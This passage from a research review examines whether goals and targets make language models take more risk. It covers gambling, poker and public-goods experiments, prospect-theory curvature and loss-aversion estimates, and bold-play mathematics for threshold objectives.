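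| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 51.4% → 67.6% | 88.1% → 93.3% | 15.8% → 54.1% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 21.4% → 42.4% | 1.6% → 4.8% | 30.6% → 67.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7.0% → 10.8% | 20.5% → 28.3% | 0.0% → 20.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 10.6% → 10.9% | 0.9% → 0.4% | 0.0% → 35.2% |

The bankruptcy rate rose most in GPT-4o-mini, by 33 percentage points, and least in Gemma, by 0.3 points, which could be chance. The average increase was 24.5 points for the four closed models but only 2.0 points for Llama and Gemma.

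The GPT figures for the highest-variance gamble are reliable for the direction of the effect but not its size. Many replies hit a length limit before reaching a final decision, and the scoring program then recorded the last option mentioned as the choice. In the complete replies, GPT chose this gamble about 5% of the time without a target and 20% to 26% of the time with one.

### What the target changed

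Comparing a target with the reward instruction resembles the human experiments that compared specific goals with "do your best", but the two instructions differ in more than the presence of a number. Every gamble in the investment game loses money on average, so a model can maximise its expected balance by stopping at once. A model that has set a target above $100 must keep gambling to reach it, so it may keep playing whether or not its preference for risk has changed.

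Claude's bankruptcy rate doubled when it had a target, but it still chose the highest-variance gamble in fewer than 5% of decisions. It must have lost most of its money on the other two gambles, perhaps by staking more or playing for longer. Bankruptcy therefore reflects persistence and bet size as well as a preference for risk. The choice between gambles is a better measure of that preference, and the average effect on that choice was smaller, at about 11 points.

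Prospect theory predicts only part of this result. Suppose a model has $100, has set a target of $200 and can stake $10. Under Tversky and Kahneman's 1992 value function, leaving out loss aversion (λ) and probability weighting, stopping has a loss of 57.54 units, while the 10% gamble has an average loss of 57.72 and the 50% gamble 58.03. Stopping is still the best option, but the target makes the 10% gamble, which has the highest variance, better than the 50% gamble, which has the lowest. The order of the two gambles reverses if the reference point is the $100 in hand.

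Diminishing sensitivity can therefore explain a shift from safer to riskier gambles, but in this example it does not explain why a model would gamble at all. A model that weighted probabilities as people do would overweight the 10% chance of winning enough to prefer that gamble to stopping. But none of the four models that Bini and colleagues tested for this showed the human pattern.

Models also raised their targets during play. They did so in 11–17% of games when the prompt didn't ask for a target and in 48–50% when it did. These figures count loose phrases such as "reach $150" as targets. When Lee and colleagues counted only explicit targets, the share rose from about zero to 25–37%.

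Some models set a new target after a loss and others after a win. In one game, GPT-4o-mini had fallen to $70 and aimed to get back to $100. In another, it had $200 and aimed for at least $500. If the target is the reference point, a model that doubles its money and then moves the target to $500 is below its reference point again, and so still facing a loss. But Gemma went bankrupt hardly more often with a target than without one, even though it raised the target in about a third of the games in which it set one.

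Because the models set their own targets, these games cannot show how a larger shortfall affects risk-taking. A model already inclined to gamble may choose a higher target, so large shortfalls could accompany risky choices without causing them. An experimenter could test the effect by randomly assigning models with $100 a fixed target of $110, $150 or $300.

The models' explanations fit the idea of a reference point, though the evidence is weak. In the slot-machine games, all six models used phrases about recovering or winning back money more often when there was a target. Lee and colleagues suggest that models tend to reset their reference point after a loss and use it to justify a bolder bet. Their evidence is a keyword search that they did not check against human readers' judgements. A model may also write about recovering losses because the prompt asked for a target and the model is now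 below it.

### Revising the bet after a loss

Letting the models choose their bets had a separate effect. In the slot-machine game, between 0% and 3.1% of games ended in bankruptcy when every bet was $10, depending on the model. When the models chose their own bets, 5% to 72% did. Part of this difference comes from the size of the bets, because a single large bet can end the game even at the start, when a $10 bet can't.

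To find out what else contributed, Lee and colleagues gave Llama one additional freedom at a time:

| Betting rule | Bankruptcy | Average rounds | Average bet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed bet of $70 | 2% | 1.0 | $67.80 |
| Model chooses one bet of up to $70 and keeps it | 5% | 1.9 | $36.60 |
| Model chooses a new bet of up to $70 each round | 85% | 15.9 | $30.90 |
| Model chooses a new bet of up to $100 each round | 80% | 15.1 | $31.10 |

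Llama's bankruptcy rate jumped only when it could revise its bet. It then bet less per round than when the bet was fixed, but played about 16 times as many rounds. It always bet again after its first loss, compared with 18% of the time when the bet was fixed at $70. Part of this difference arises because Llama placed no bet in 39% of the fixed-bet games. In a similar comparison, Gemma's bankruptcy rate rose less, from 1% to 15%.

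When Lee and colleagues kept the maximum bet the same, the freedom to choose also raised bankruptcy in three closed models, by an average of 7 to 45 points depending on the maximum. But those games used all five extra sentences, including the request for a target. With the basic prompt, two of the three models never went bankrupt under either rule. The freedom to revise a bet may therefore matter most when the prompt gives the model a reason to keep playing.

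The models went bankrupt less often when Lee and colleagues told them that the game lost money on average and that stopping at once had the highest expected value. When the models could choose their bets, this information reduced bankruptcy from 82% to 47% in Llama, from 32% to 2% in Gemini and from 15% to zero in Gemma. Among prompts with the same number of extra sentences, giving both the payout and the chance of winning lowered bankruptcy by only 5 to 8 percentage points.

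All six models are now old, and most are small. Newer models may respond less to a target. Most of the recent models tested in *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues, 2026) were close to risk neutral, although that benchmark did not test self-set targets.

### Rich and poor personas

An experimenter can also assign the goal. In Dubedy (2026), in *Persona-Conditioned Risk Behavior in Large Language Models*, GPT-4.1 played a slot machine as a rich, middle-income or poor person. Each persona came with its own balance and a goal in words:

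| Persona | Starting balance | Goal | Average rounds | Average bet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rich | $10,000 | "Preserve wealth and avoid unnecessary risk." | 1.1 | $9.64 |
| Middle-income | $500 | "Achieve steady growth while managing risk." | 7.8 | $22.48 |
| Poor | $50 | "Take calculated risks to improve your financial situation." | 37.4 | $6.74 |

A win paid twice the stake, but the model was not told its chance of winning. One machine paid out half the time and another 35% of the time. A third started at 40%, and the chance rose after each loss, which rewarded patience. Dubedy ran 50 sessions of up to 50 rounds for each persona on each machine.

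The rich persona usually stopped without placing a bet, while more than half of the poor persona's sessions reached the limit. This order was the same on all three machines. The poor persona made the smallest bets in dollars, but they averaged 13.5% of its starting balance, compared with 4.5% for the middle-income persona.

Dubedy interprets these results using prospect theory, treating the poor persona as facing losses and the rich persona as secure. The design cannot support that conclusion because the balance, the identity and the goal all changed together. The goals also included instructions about how much risk to take, so a model that only followed its instructions would stop early as the rich persona and keep playing as the poor one.

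In reply to a similar worry, Dubedy argues that the behaviour went beyond the prompt, which did not tell the poor persona to play 34 times as many rounds as the rich one, or to label its strategy risk seeking in 85% of them. But an instruction to take risks could produce both results without any reference point. The size of the difference does not separate the explanations either, because a model that follows an instruction consistently will also produce a large difference.

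It is also unclear what the poor persona was supposed to have lost. The prompt gave it $50 and told it to improve its situation, but mentioned neither earlier wealth nor an amount it had to reach. Every win was a gain relative to that $50. A better experiment would mix the three ingredients, for example by giving the rich persona the poor persona's goal. If the rich persona then kept playing, the goal's wording would be the likely cause.

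### A stated goal in a group game

Goals do not always make models take more risk. In *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026), six players started with 40 units each and could put 0, 2 or 4 units into a shared pool in each of ten rounds. If the pool reached 120 units, they kept whatever they had not contributed. If it fell short, there was a known chance that they would all lose what they had left. In the games that tested the effect of a stated goal, all six players were copies of the same model.

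The risky choice in this game is to keep the money. If nobody contributes and the chance of disaster is 10%, each player ends with 36 units on average. If everyone pays an equal share of 20, each player keeps 20 for certain. Keeping the money is therefore a good gamble at 10%, but at 90% it leaves each player with only 4 units on average. When there is no chance of disaster, contributing wastes money.

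Huynh and colleagues assigned each group a target of 120. They varied the chance of disaster, but every group started equally far from the target. They also tested a personal goal. Their basic prompt used charged words such as "disaster" and did not specify what a player should want. One variant replaced those words with neutral ones. Another kept the neutral wording and added that "the only thing that matters to you is your own final cash payoff".

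The table shows the average contribution per player over the whole game. The third column combines games with a 10% chance of disaster and games with a 90% chance.

| Model | Neutral wording, no risk | Goal stated, no risk | Neutral wording, 10% and 90% risk | Goal stated, 10% risk | Goal stated, 90% risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 18.0 | 0.3 | 21.0 | 19.8 | 20.2 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 19.9 | 1.4 | 20.0 | 20.2 | 20.0 |
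| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.4 | 0.2 | 19.4 | 7.7 | 20.1 |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.1 | 4.8 | 18.7 | 6.4 | 10.1 |
| Grok 4.20 | 39.8 | 36.7 | 39.7 | 36.7 | 38.7 |

The goal had its clearest effect when there was no risk. Claude, Gemini and Qwen contributed far less once they were told that only their own payoff mattered. They were following the goal without taking a gamble.

The same sentence had mixed effects when there was a risk. Claude and Gemini still paid their equal share at a 10% risk, where keeping the money was a good gamble. GPT-5.6 Luna kept much more of its money at 10% and paid its full share at 90%, so it gambled only when the odds were good. Qwen contributed less at both risk levels, even though keeping the money was a bad gamble at 90%. Grok paid far more than its share under every prompt.

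The stated goal led to more risk taking in two of the five models, and the change suited the odds in only one of them. The evidence is limited to one version of the goal sentence and ten games per condition. The sentence names no amount, so it is closer to the reward instruction in the investment game than to a target.

In some games that mixed two models, the pool was 12 units short before the last round, so an equal share from each player would just reach the target. Gemini almost always contributed in this position, but Qwen contributed nothing in 92% of cases. When Qwen played with copies of itself, it skipped the last round just as often when its contribution was unnecessary, so the shortfall did not cause its behaviour. The prompt also listed past contributions without their total, so a model had to add them up to know the shortfall.

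### Playing poker with fewer chips

Dubedy's poor persona combined scarcity with a goal, but a poker experiment tested scarcity separately. In *Behavioural Signatures of Risk-Sensitive Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Rong, Huang and colleagues, 2026), six models played no-limit Texas Hold'em, usually with 1,000 chips each. Players in this game receive two private cards and decide whether to put chips into the pot before any shared cards appear. The researchers measured how often each model entered the pot at this stage and how often it raised the bet.

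They then cut one model's chips to 500 or 100 and left the other players with 1,000. Each condition had ten runs of 100 hands. Most models became more cautious. The drop in hands entered was largest for Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5-Pro and also clear for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. GPT-5.4 still entered many hands but raised less often when it had only 100 chips. Gemini 3.1 Pro barely changed. Rong and colleagues found no general tendency to take desperate risks when short of chips.

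Most models also became more cautious when the game became more expensive for everyone. The researchers increased the big blind, a bet that one player must make before each hand, from 10 chips to 200. All the models except Gemini then entered fewer hands.

These results count against the idea that a low balance is enough to make a model gamble. Together with the flaw in Dubedy's design, they make it more likely that the poor persona kept playing because of its instructions. But the comparison is indirect, since the models and the games were different. A small stack also changes the best poker strategy, because the player can't win or lose as much in a single hand. The models may have adjusted their strategy without any change in their attitude to risk.

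Rong and colleagues' experiment does not test whether a goal acts as a reference point, because they did not tell the model how many chips it needed. They asked it for a legal action and told it to consider its position, the odds and the size of each stack. A player with 100 chips was poor compared with the others but had no target to fall short of. The researchers could add a target by telling some of the models that they must finish with at least 500 chips.

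### A short game with one dollar

Another experiment varied the number of rounds while keeping the options and the starting balance the same. In *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints* (Jarne Ornia, Bishop and colleagues, 2025), models had $1 and chose between two coins. The silver coin always paid $1. The golden coin had a 50% chance of winning $10 and a 50% chance of losing $10. The game lasted either 3 or 10 rounds but ended early if the player ran out of money. The prompt told the model to maximise its expected returns and asked which coin it would pick first.

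The golden coin's average payoff is zero, but it can still be the better choice for a player with $1, who can lose only that dollar if the game simply stops when the money runs out. In the three-round game, a player who starts with gold and then makes the best choices ends with $6.88 on average, compared with $6.50 for one who starts with silver. With ten rounds, the safe silver coin does better. Ten silver flips turn $1 into $11 for certain, while one golden flip followed by silver ones leads to $20 half the time and nothing otherwise.

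Jarne Ornia and colleagues gave both versions to three reasoning models: o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. All three chose gold in the short game and silver in the long one. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, which are not reasoning models, chose silver in both. When prompted to think as little as possible, the reasoning models also chose silver in the short game.

The researchers offered these replies as an illustration, not a statistical test, and the prompt contained no target. But the example shows that a model can switch to a gamble under pressure without being risk-seeking. The model had a low balance and little time left, as someone about to miss a goal might, but the gamble also had the higher expected final balance. The models that worked through the rounds chose the gamble, while those that compared only the average payoff of each flip did not.

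## The case that models choose by expected value

On the opposing view, models may not share human risk preferences at all, and most current models calculate each option's average payoff and choose the option with the highest. Such a model gives every dollar equal weight, so its exponent α is 1, and a target gives it no reason to gamble. In the earlier example, someone with $100 and a goal of $200 ends up $80 short if they take the sure $20. The 50% chance of $40 leaves them either $60 or $100 short, which is also $80 on average, so neither option is better without diminishing sensitivity.

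This view is also consistent with much of the evidence for human-like choices. Payne's three options had the same expected value, as did the options in Bini and colleagues' questions about $500 and $1,000. Expected value can't settle a choice between equal options, so a model could follow human habits only in those cases. The gambling games are harder to explain, because several models kept making bets that lose money on average once they had set a target.

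### Reported feelings and actual choices

*The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, by Joseph Marks and Marius Vollberg, compares how nine post-trained models rate outcomes with how they choose between them. In the rating task, each model had a 50% chance of winning or losing an amount between £0.20 and £12, and rated how that result would feel from −50 (very unhappy) to 50 (very happy).

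In the choice task, each model chose between a 50:50 gamble and a sure amount. A third of the gambles could result only in gains and a third only in losses. The rest could result in either, and for these the sure amount was £0. Each model made 90 choices in each of 30 runs, or 2,700 in total, with a separate prompt for every choice.

Marks and Vollberg fitted the ratings with the same kind of power function that prospect theory uses and found strong curvature, with exponents between 0.01 and 0.37. At an exponent of 0.01, a win of 20p gets almost the same rating as a win of £12. The limited rating scale may explain part of the curvature, since a model that rates a small win at 40 has little room to rate a large one higher.

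The models also reported stronger feelings about gains than about equal losses, the reverse of loss aversion. Gemini 3 Flash rated gains of £6 to £12 at about 50 and losses of the same size at about −25. Eight of the nine models showed this pattern at every amount, and Llama 3.1 70B showed it above about £2. A base model showed it too.

The curvature almost disappeared when GPT-5 nano and Kimi K2.5 rated 40 outcomes in a single list and so could compare them. Their exponents rose to between 0.87 and 0.98. In 25 of its 30 runs, GPT-5 nano repeated the amounts as its ratings, giving 12 to a win of £12 and −12 to a loss of £12. When the two models rated one outcome at a time but could see their earlier answers, the exponents were between 0.34 and 0.56. A second study with stock prices found the same progression.

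This matters for goals because a choice always involves a comparison. A model asked about a single result might report nearly as much disappointment at falling $20 short of a goal as at falling $100 short. It might still give the $100 shortfall five times as much weight when choosing between options that lead to the two shortfalls.

Marks and Vollberg also tried to predict the choices of GPT-5 nano and Kimi from the models' own ratings. The ratings usually predicted choices less accurately than the amounts of money did. They did better for Kimi when its earlier ratings were in the prompt, but differences in monetary preferences between runs could explain that result.

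The next table shows how often each model took the gamble. The last three columns give the prospect theory parameters for gambles with both a possible gain and a possible loss.

| Model | Took the gamble when its expected value was higher | When it was lower | When it was equal | α for gains | α for losses | λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano | 99.9% | 0.2% | 14.0% | 0.51 | 0.50 | 1.03 |
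| GPT-5.2 | 99.2% | 2.6% | 27.8% | 0.65 | 0.63 | 1.08 |
| Grok 4.3 | 97.2% | 8.6% | 38.1% | 0.92 | 0.89 | 1.08 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 96.9% | 5.6% | 26.4% | 0.34 | 0.34 | 1.04 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 94.3% | 10.0% | 38.1% | 0.39 | 0.38 | 1.05 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 83.5% | 10.8% | 31.6% | 0.97 | 0.91 | 1.19 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 73.0% | 21.2% | 22.7% | 0.22 | 0.22 | 1.03 |
| GPT-4o mini | 82.9% | 53.6% | 56.6% | 0.27 | 0.23 | 0.88 |
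| Llama 4 Maverick | 31.9% | 22.8% | 10.8% | 0.44 | 0.31 | 1.59 |

The first five models followed expected value closely. GPT-4o mini gambled too often, and Llama 4 Maverick rarely gambled, even when gambling had the higher expected value. The loss aversion factor λ was between 0.88 and 1.59, well below the 2.25 that Tversky and Kahneman found in people. It was close to 1 in most models, which means they weighted losses and gains about equally.

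Kimi followed expected value less reliably in a longer prompt that showed its earlier ratings and choices. It took 74% of the gambles with a higher expected value and 26% of those with a lower one. GPT-5 nano's choices hardly changed.

### How curved are the choices?

λ cancels when every outcome falls short of the target, so the goal hypothesis depends on the exponent. All the exponents in the table are below 1, which seems to contradict the idea that models value money linearly.

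The size of the exponent makes a large difference. The next table shows the smallest sure amount that the person with $100 would accept instead of a 50% chance of $40, leaving out probability weighting.

| Exponent α | No goal | Goal of $200 | Goal of $140 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $20.00 | $20.00 | $20.00 |
| 0.88 (people, 1992) | $18.20 | $20.30 | $21.80 |
| 0.5 | $10.00 | $21.30 | $30.00 |
| 0.34 | $5.20 | $21.70 | $34.80 |

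The estimates don't support the conclusion that Gemini 3 Flash really has an exponent of 0.34, because they come from gambles that reveal little about curvature. With an exponent that low, a goal of $140 would have a huge effect on the model. In a 50:50 gamble against a sure £0, a person with the same exponent α for gains and losses should accept whenever the possible win is more than λ^(1/α) times the possible loss. When λ is close to 1, this factor stays fairly close to 1 for a wide range of exponents.

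By their fitted parameters, Claude Sonnet 4.5 would risk losing £5 for a possible win of about £5.46, and Gemini 3 Flash for a possible win of about £5.63. Their attitudes to these gambles are almost the same, although their exponents are very different. Seven of the nine models would risk £5 for a possible win of between £5.10 and £5.70, whereas the median student in Tversky and Kahneman's experiment wanted about twice the possible loss.

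The exponent instead depends mostly on how a model's reliability changes with the stakes. The statistical method assumes that a model makes fewer mistakes when the options differ more in value. If value is linear, a gamble between winning £12 and losing £6 is 30 times as attractive as one between winning 40p and losing 20p, so the method predicts many more mistakes on the small gamble. A model that calculates both averages correctly makes few mistakes on either. A lower exponent fits that pattern better, so a model that does the arithmetic accurately can appear to have a strongly curved value function.

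Someone with an exponent of 0.34 would take a sure £2 over a 50% chance of winning £10, and would accept a 50% chance of losing £10 to avoid a sure loss of £2. Both choices have the lower expected value. Gemini cannot have made such choices often, since it took 97% of the gambles with a higher expected value and only 6% of those with a lower one.

The results therefore count against strong curvature in the first five models, but they don't rule out curvature as mild as that found in people. At an exponent of 0.88, a 50% chance of £10 is worth about £4.55, while its expected value is £5. The fixed list of sure amounts had nothing between those two figures. Nearly every other gamble with only gains or only losses had the same gap, so exponents of 0.88 and 1 almost always predict the same choice unless the two options have equal expected values.

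### When the expected values are equal

Eight of the nine models usually took the sure option when the expected values were equal. This result does not by itself show simple caution, which would count against risk seeking below a goal, because it combines three kinds of choice for which prospect theory makes different predictions. The theory predicts that people will take the sure amount when the gamble offers only gains, usually take it when the gamble could bring a gain or a loss, and gamble when all the outcomes are losses.

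Marks and Vollberg report a single percentage for all three kinds of gamble, so their figures don't show how a model treats losses. They used the same rule to build the gambles that could only win and those that could only lose, so ties should be about equally common in both. Judging by how often ties occurred among the mixed gambles in the stock-price study, roughly two in five of all the ties were between losses. A model that gambled on every one of those and on no others would gamble on about 39% of all ties. Grok 4.3 and Kimi K2.5 both gambled on 38%.

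That could be a coincidence, because a model that gambled on a random third of all ties would have a similar rate. GPT-5 nano's rate is more informative, because it gambled on only 14% of ties. Even if all of those gambles were on ties between losses, it must have accepted the sure loss most of the time. The model that followed expected value most closely was therefore not generally risk seeking for losses.

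In the stock-price study, GPT-5 nano and Kimi never gambled on a tie when each choice had its own prompt. But every gamble in that study could rise or fall, and the sure option was not to buy. Either very slight loss aversion or a habit of doing nothing without a reason to act would produce that result. Marks and Vollberg have published the individual choices, so other researchers could separate the ties between losses from the rest without a new experiment.

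### Reasoning and conversational models

In *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, a second group of researchers (Luise Ge, Yongyan Zhang and Yevgeniy Vorobeychik) gave the same problems to 20 models and 360 people in the United States. Seven of the models were widely used frontier models, such as GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-R1. The other 13 were open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, including six intermediate training stages of the Olmo 3 models.

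The problems came from three pairs of options. Each pair had a gain version and a loss version, and the models saw the options in both orders. They answered with a choice alone, or with a choice and either one sentence of explanation or a brief mathematical explanation. Each model answered each prompt ten times. Ge and colleagues also replaced the stated probabilities with a list of 20 or 100 past payoffs, so the model had to infer the odds.

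The choices of the leading reasoning models (GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) had correlations of 0.86 to 1 with those of an agent that always maximises expected value. The correlations were below 0.5 for the conversational models (GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-Chat, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5).

The conversational models did not choose much like people either. Of the seven, Claude Haiku's choices correlated most closely with the human participants', at 0.42. The participants' choices had a correlation of only 0.14 with expected value, perhaps because Ge and colleagues chose problems on which people tend to depart from it. Much of the difference between the conversational and reasoning models was due to inconsistency. The conversational models' answers changed with the order of the options and the type of explanation, while those of most of the leading reasoning models changed little.

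Lists of past payoffs moved all seven models away from expected value, but the conversational models moved much further. Asking for one sentence of explanation brought most models closer to expected value. Asking for mathematics often moved them further away, so showing more work did not always help.

The framing effect that Ge and colleagues found mainly in conversational models was weaker in people. It is also hard to interpret, because changing "win $100" to "lose $100" changed the outcome as well as the wording. The problem about saving 200 of 600 people, by contrast, describes the same result in two ways.

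Another problem with the measure of sensitivity is that it counts a model as consistent if the option it prefers for gains is the one it rejects for losses. Someone who maximises expected value meets this standard, since the gamble with the larger average gain also has the larger average loss. But so does someone who takes a sure gain and gambles to avoid a sure loss, as prospect theory predicts people will. A high score therefore shows that a model reverses its preference between gains and losses, but the model may still have this human pattern.

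The overall match with expected value is better evidence, but it doesn't rule out curvature as large as people's either. The last column of this table gives the exponents at which a person who did not distort probabilities would still prefer the option with the higher average gain.

| Option A | Option B | Higher average gain | Exponents that give the same choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33% chance of $100 | 34% chance of $96 | A, $33.00 against $32.64 | Above 0.73 |
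| 80% chance of $5,000 | $3,500 for certain | A, $4,000 against $3,500 | Above 0.63 |
| 10% chance of $7 | 20% chance of $4 | B, $0.80 against $0.70 | Below 1.24 |

A person with Tversky and Kahneman's exponent of 0.88 and no probability weighting would make the same choices as an expected-value maximiser in all three pairs and in the versions with losses. A perfect match therefore shows that a model does not combine curvature with human probability weighting, but the model's exponent could be either 0.88 or 1.

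The fitted parameters are uncertain in the same way. When the prompt stated the probabilities, the best estimate of the exponent was 0.87 for both GPT-5.1 and the human participants. But the 95% confidence interval for GPT-5.1 runs from 1.28 to 1.35, which excludes the estimate. Quite different curves can reproduce the same few choices when combined with different probability weights. Ge and colleagues advise caution about the exact parameters.

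### Naming a price and choosing without arithmetic

A more direct way to measure curvature is to ask models for the smallest sure amount they would accept instead of a gamble, as Hartley, Hamill and colleagues (2025) did in *How Personality Traits Shape LLM Risk-Taking Behaviour*. For gambles with a negative expected value, they asked for the largest sure loss the model would accept. They used 56 gambles, repeated the questions 15 times and estimated separate exponents for gains and losses.

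For GPT-4o, Claude 3 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Gemini 1.5 Flash, the median parameters were all close to 1, as they would be for a risk-neutral agent. GPT-4o took slightly more risk than a neutral agent for gains and slightly less for losses, the opposite of the human pattern. The smaller GPT-4o mini and Claude 3 Haiku gave less stable answers, with λ at 0.74 and 1.19.

This is the clearest evidence against the curvature that the goal hypothesis needs, because losses had their own exponent. However, a model asked for an amount of money may just calculate the average and report it. Domingo and colleagues instead asked GPT-4o to choose between options, and found that it was more risk seeking when the choices involved losses. The same model may therefore look risk neutral when asked for a price, even if its choices look human-like.

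The models were also risk neutral only by default. When Hartley and colleagues told GPT-4o and Claude 3 Sonnet to adopt different personality traits, both models became risk averse or risk seeking. Openness to experience had the largest effect on GPT-4o.

Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Prospect Theory for LLMs*, tried to keep models from calculating expected values. They turned off reasoning in five models with public weights and told GPT-5 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash not to do the calculation. Each model chose one lottery from each of 35 pairs, 256 times per pair. The lotteries came from an earlier experiment in which people's choices gave an exponent of 0.67 and a λ of 2.63.

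Under these conditions, the exponents ranged from 0.43 to 0.60, so the models' value functions were more curved than the human one. If these exponents are taken at face value, the person in the $140 example would want about $27 to $32 for certain before giving up the 50% chance of $40.

Prospect theory did not describe every model well. Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 14B failed the minimum standards of fit set by Wang and colleagues. They conclude that the theory fits larger models better, and Qwen2.5 32B and Gemini 2.5 Flash had the best scores on one of the two measures of fit. But the trend is uneven, since Qwen2.5 7B met the standards that the 14B version failed.

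Loss aversion (λ) varied far more than curvature, with estimates ranging from 0.01, at which losses hardly matter, to 4.00. Wang and colleagues then replaced the numerical probabilities with phrases such as "highly likely", matched to the probability each model seemed to assign to them. In most models, the curvature exponent stayed fairly stable while λ and the probability weights shifted.

The curvature comes mainly from lotteries with only gains, and the formula applies the same exponent to losses. The experiment therefore shows that these models are cautious about gains when they cannot calculate, but it doesn't test whether they gamble to avoid losses. It also suggests that models need to do the arithmetic to follow expected value, so a goal may affect a model more when it answers at once than when it has time to work through the numbers.

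### Is the tendency fading?

The evidence on newer models is mixed. Bini and colleagues found a trend towards human-like preferences, but it comes from older models, none of which was a reasoning model. In Marks and Vollberg's data from June 2026, the older models GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.1 70B and Llama 4 Maverick departed most from expected value. Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues also found that most of the recent models in their benchmark were close to risk neutral.

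Both trends could be real if training for reasoning reversed the earlier one. Ge and colleagues found large differences between models of the same generation, such as Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash, so release date alone cannot explain the results. In pairs of related open models, the version trained for mathematical reasoning followed expected value more closely. The small GPT-5 nano followed expected value more strictly than any other model in the study that included it, so size does not explain the pattern either.

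Choices between lotteries may also be a poor guide to what a model does elsewhere. In the experiment by Fish, Sosa and Murthy, lottery choices did not predict which models gave riskier advice on personal dilemmas. So even if most new models come to make similar choices between lotteries, they may still differ in how much risk they recommend in a career decision.

The distinction between personal dilemmas and lists of payoffs matters for goals because goals usually come with a story. A sales manager who is behind target faces a situation more like a personal dilemma. A test that used only lotteries might find that a goal had no effect on a model, even if that model would recommend a risky plan to the sales manager. Tests should therefore include the same target in both kinds of problem.

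### What happens when a goal moves the reference point

None of these experiments gave the model a target. Wang and colleagues fixed the reference point at zero in their formula. Marks and Vollberg told the models to select the option they would prefer, and the other two studies also presented the amounts as simple wins and losses. The results show how models value changes from their current position, but not how a goal would affect their choices.

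In prospect theory, the value function keeps its shape when the reference point moves, so a model that values money linearly around zero should also value it linearly around a goal of $200. Adding that goal to the choice between $20 and a 50% chance of $40 should then make no difference, because both options fall short of it.

The prediction assumes that the curve keeps its shape, which it may not do in models. The ratings of GPT-5 nano and Kimi went from strongly curved to almost straight when the prompt contained other outcomes to compare. A goal might likewise change the curve's shape as well as the point from which the model measures gains and losses. Experimenters would need to measure each model's curvature with and without the goal, using sure amounts only a few per cent apart.

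The measurement without a goal would also help explain any effect that appeared. Suppose a model with an exponent close to 1 chose the 50% chance of $40 over a sure $30 once it had a goal of $140. A shift in the reference point along its existing value function could not explain that choice.

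## Whether a missed target changes preferences or becomes the task

A model that gambles when it is short of a target may do so because the shortfall changes how it values money, as it would under the goal hypothesis. Or it may treat reaching the target as its task and choose the option most likely to succeed. It then has a threshold objective, which *Prospect Theory and Optimal Risky Choices with Goals* writes as a reward of 1 for any total at or above the goal and 0 for any total below it. Under this objective, missing the goal by $1 is as bad as missing it by $100.

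An agent whose only objective is to reach a target can prefer a gamble without being biased. If it needs $40, it will turn down a sure $39 for a 50% chance of $40, even if it judges every probability correctly and has no aversion to losses.

### Bold play

The mathematicians Lester Dubins and Leonard Savage worked out how such an agent should bet in a casino. Their gambler makes even-money bets, each with less than a 50% chance of winning, and stops after reaching a target or going broke. They proved that no strategy is more likely to reach the target than bold play, which means staking everything, or just the amount still needed if that is smaller.

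Siegrist's *How to Gamble If You Must* compares bold play with "timid play", in which the gambler makes the same small bet each time. Suppose the gambler has $100, wants $200 and wins each bet with probability p = 0.45. If the gambler splits the $100 into n equal stakes, Siegrist's formula gives the probability of reaching $200 as 1/(1 + ((1 − p)/p)^n).

| Stake per bet | Chance of reaching $200 |
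|---|---|
| $100 | 45% |
| $50 | 40% |
| $10 | 12% |
| $1 | About 1 in 500 million |

Small bets do so badly because the gambler stakes more money in total, and every dollar staked loses 10 cents on average. A single $100 bet costs $10 on average. A gambler who bets $10 at a time makes, on average, about 76 bets before the game ends, stakes about $763 in total and loses about $76 of the original $100.

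A gambler playing boldly stakes no more than they need to reach the target. With $100 and a target of $150, they should stake $50, and they have about a 60% chance of success if they continue to play boldly after a loss. When the odds favour the gambler, small bets are better. If they won each bet 55% of the time, $10 bets would turn $100 into $200 in 88% of games, while a single $100 bet would succeed in only 55%. So a threshold agent has no general taste for risk, but bets boldly when the odds are against it and cautiously when they are in its favour.

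### Choices that separate the two explanations

A threshold agent and one that values outcomes relative to the goal would make the same choice in many cases. If they have $100 and a goal of $140, both prefer a 50% chance of gaining $40 to a sure gain of $20. To tell them apart, an experimenter needs choices in which the chance of reaching the goal favors one option and the size of the shortfall favors the other.

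One such choice offers the same two options with a goal of $200. If this is the last decision, neither option can reach the goal, so a threshold agent has no reason to prefer the gamble. Diminishing sensitivity still makes the gamble slightly better for a reference-dependent agent.

When only a long shot can reach the goal, the difference reverses, and the threshold agent takes more risk than the reference-dependent one. Suppose the agent has $100, needs $150 and can take either a sure $40 or a 5% chance of $50. A threshold agent takes the gamble because the sure $40 can't reach the goal, although the gamble's expected value is $37.50 lower. For a reference-dependent agent with Tversky and Kahneman's 1992 parameters, the sure $40 leaves a shortfall of $10, worth about −17. The gamble leaves a shortfall of $50 in 95% of cases and is worth about −67. Human-like probability weighting raises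 the gamble's value only to about −60. Without that weighting, this agent would take any sure amount above $2.83 over the gamble, while the threshold agent would refuse any sure amount below $50.

An agent that maximises expected value would also take the sure $40, so the long shot can reveal a threshold objective but can't show that the goal has become a reference point. For that, an experimenter can keep the chance of reaching the goal the same and change only the misses. With a goal of $150 again, compare these options:

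- a 20% chance of $50, and otherwise $20
- a 20% chance of $50, a 40% chance of $40, and otherwise nothing.

Both options reach the goal 20% of the time and pay $26 on average, so neither a threshold agent nor an expected-value maximiser prefers one over the other. The reference-dependent agent values the first at about −35.9 and the second at about −35.0. It prefers the second because its outcomes below the goal are more spread out.

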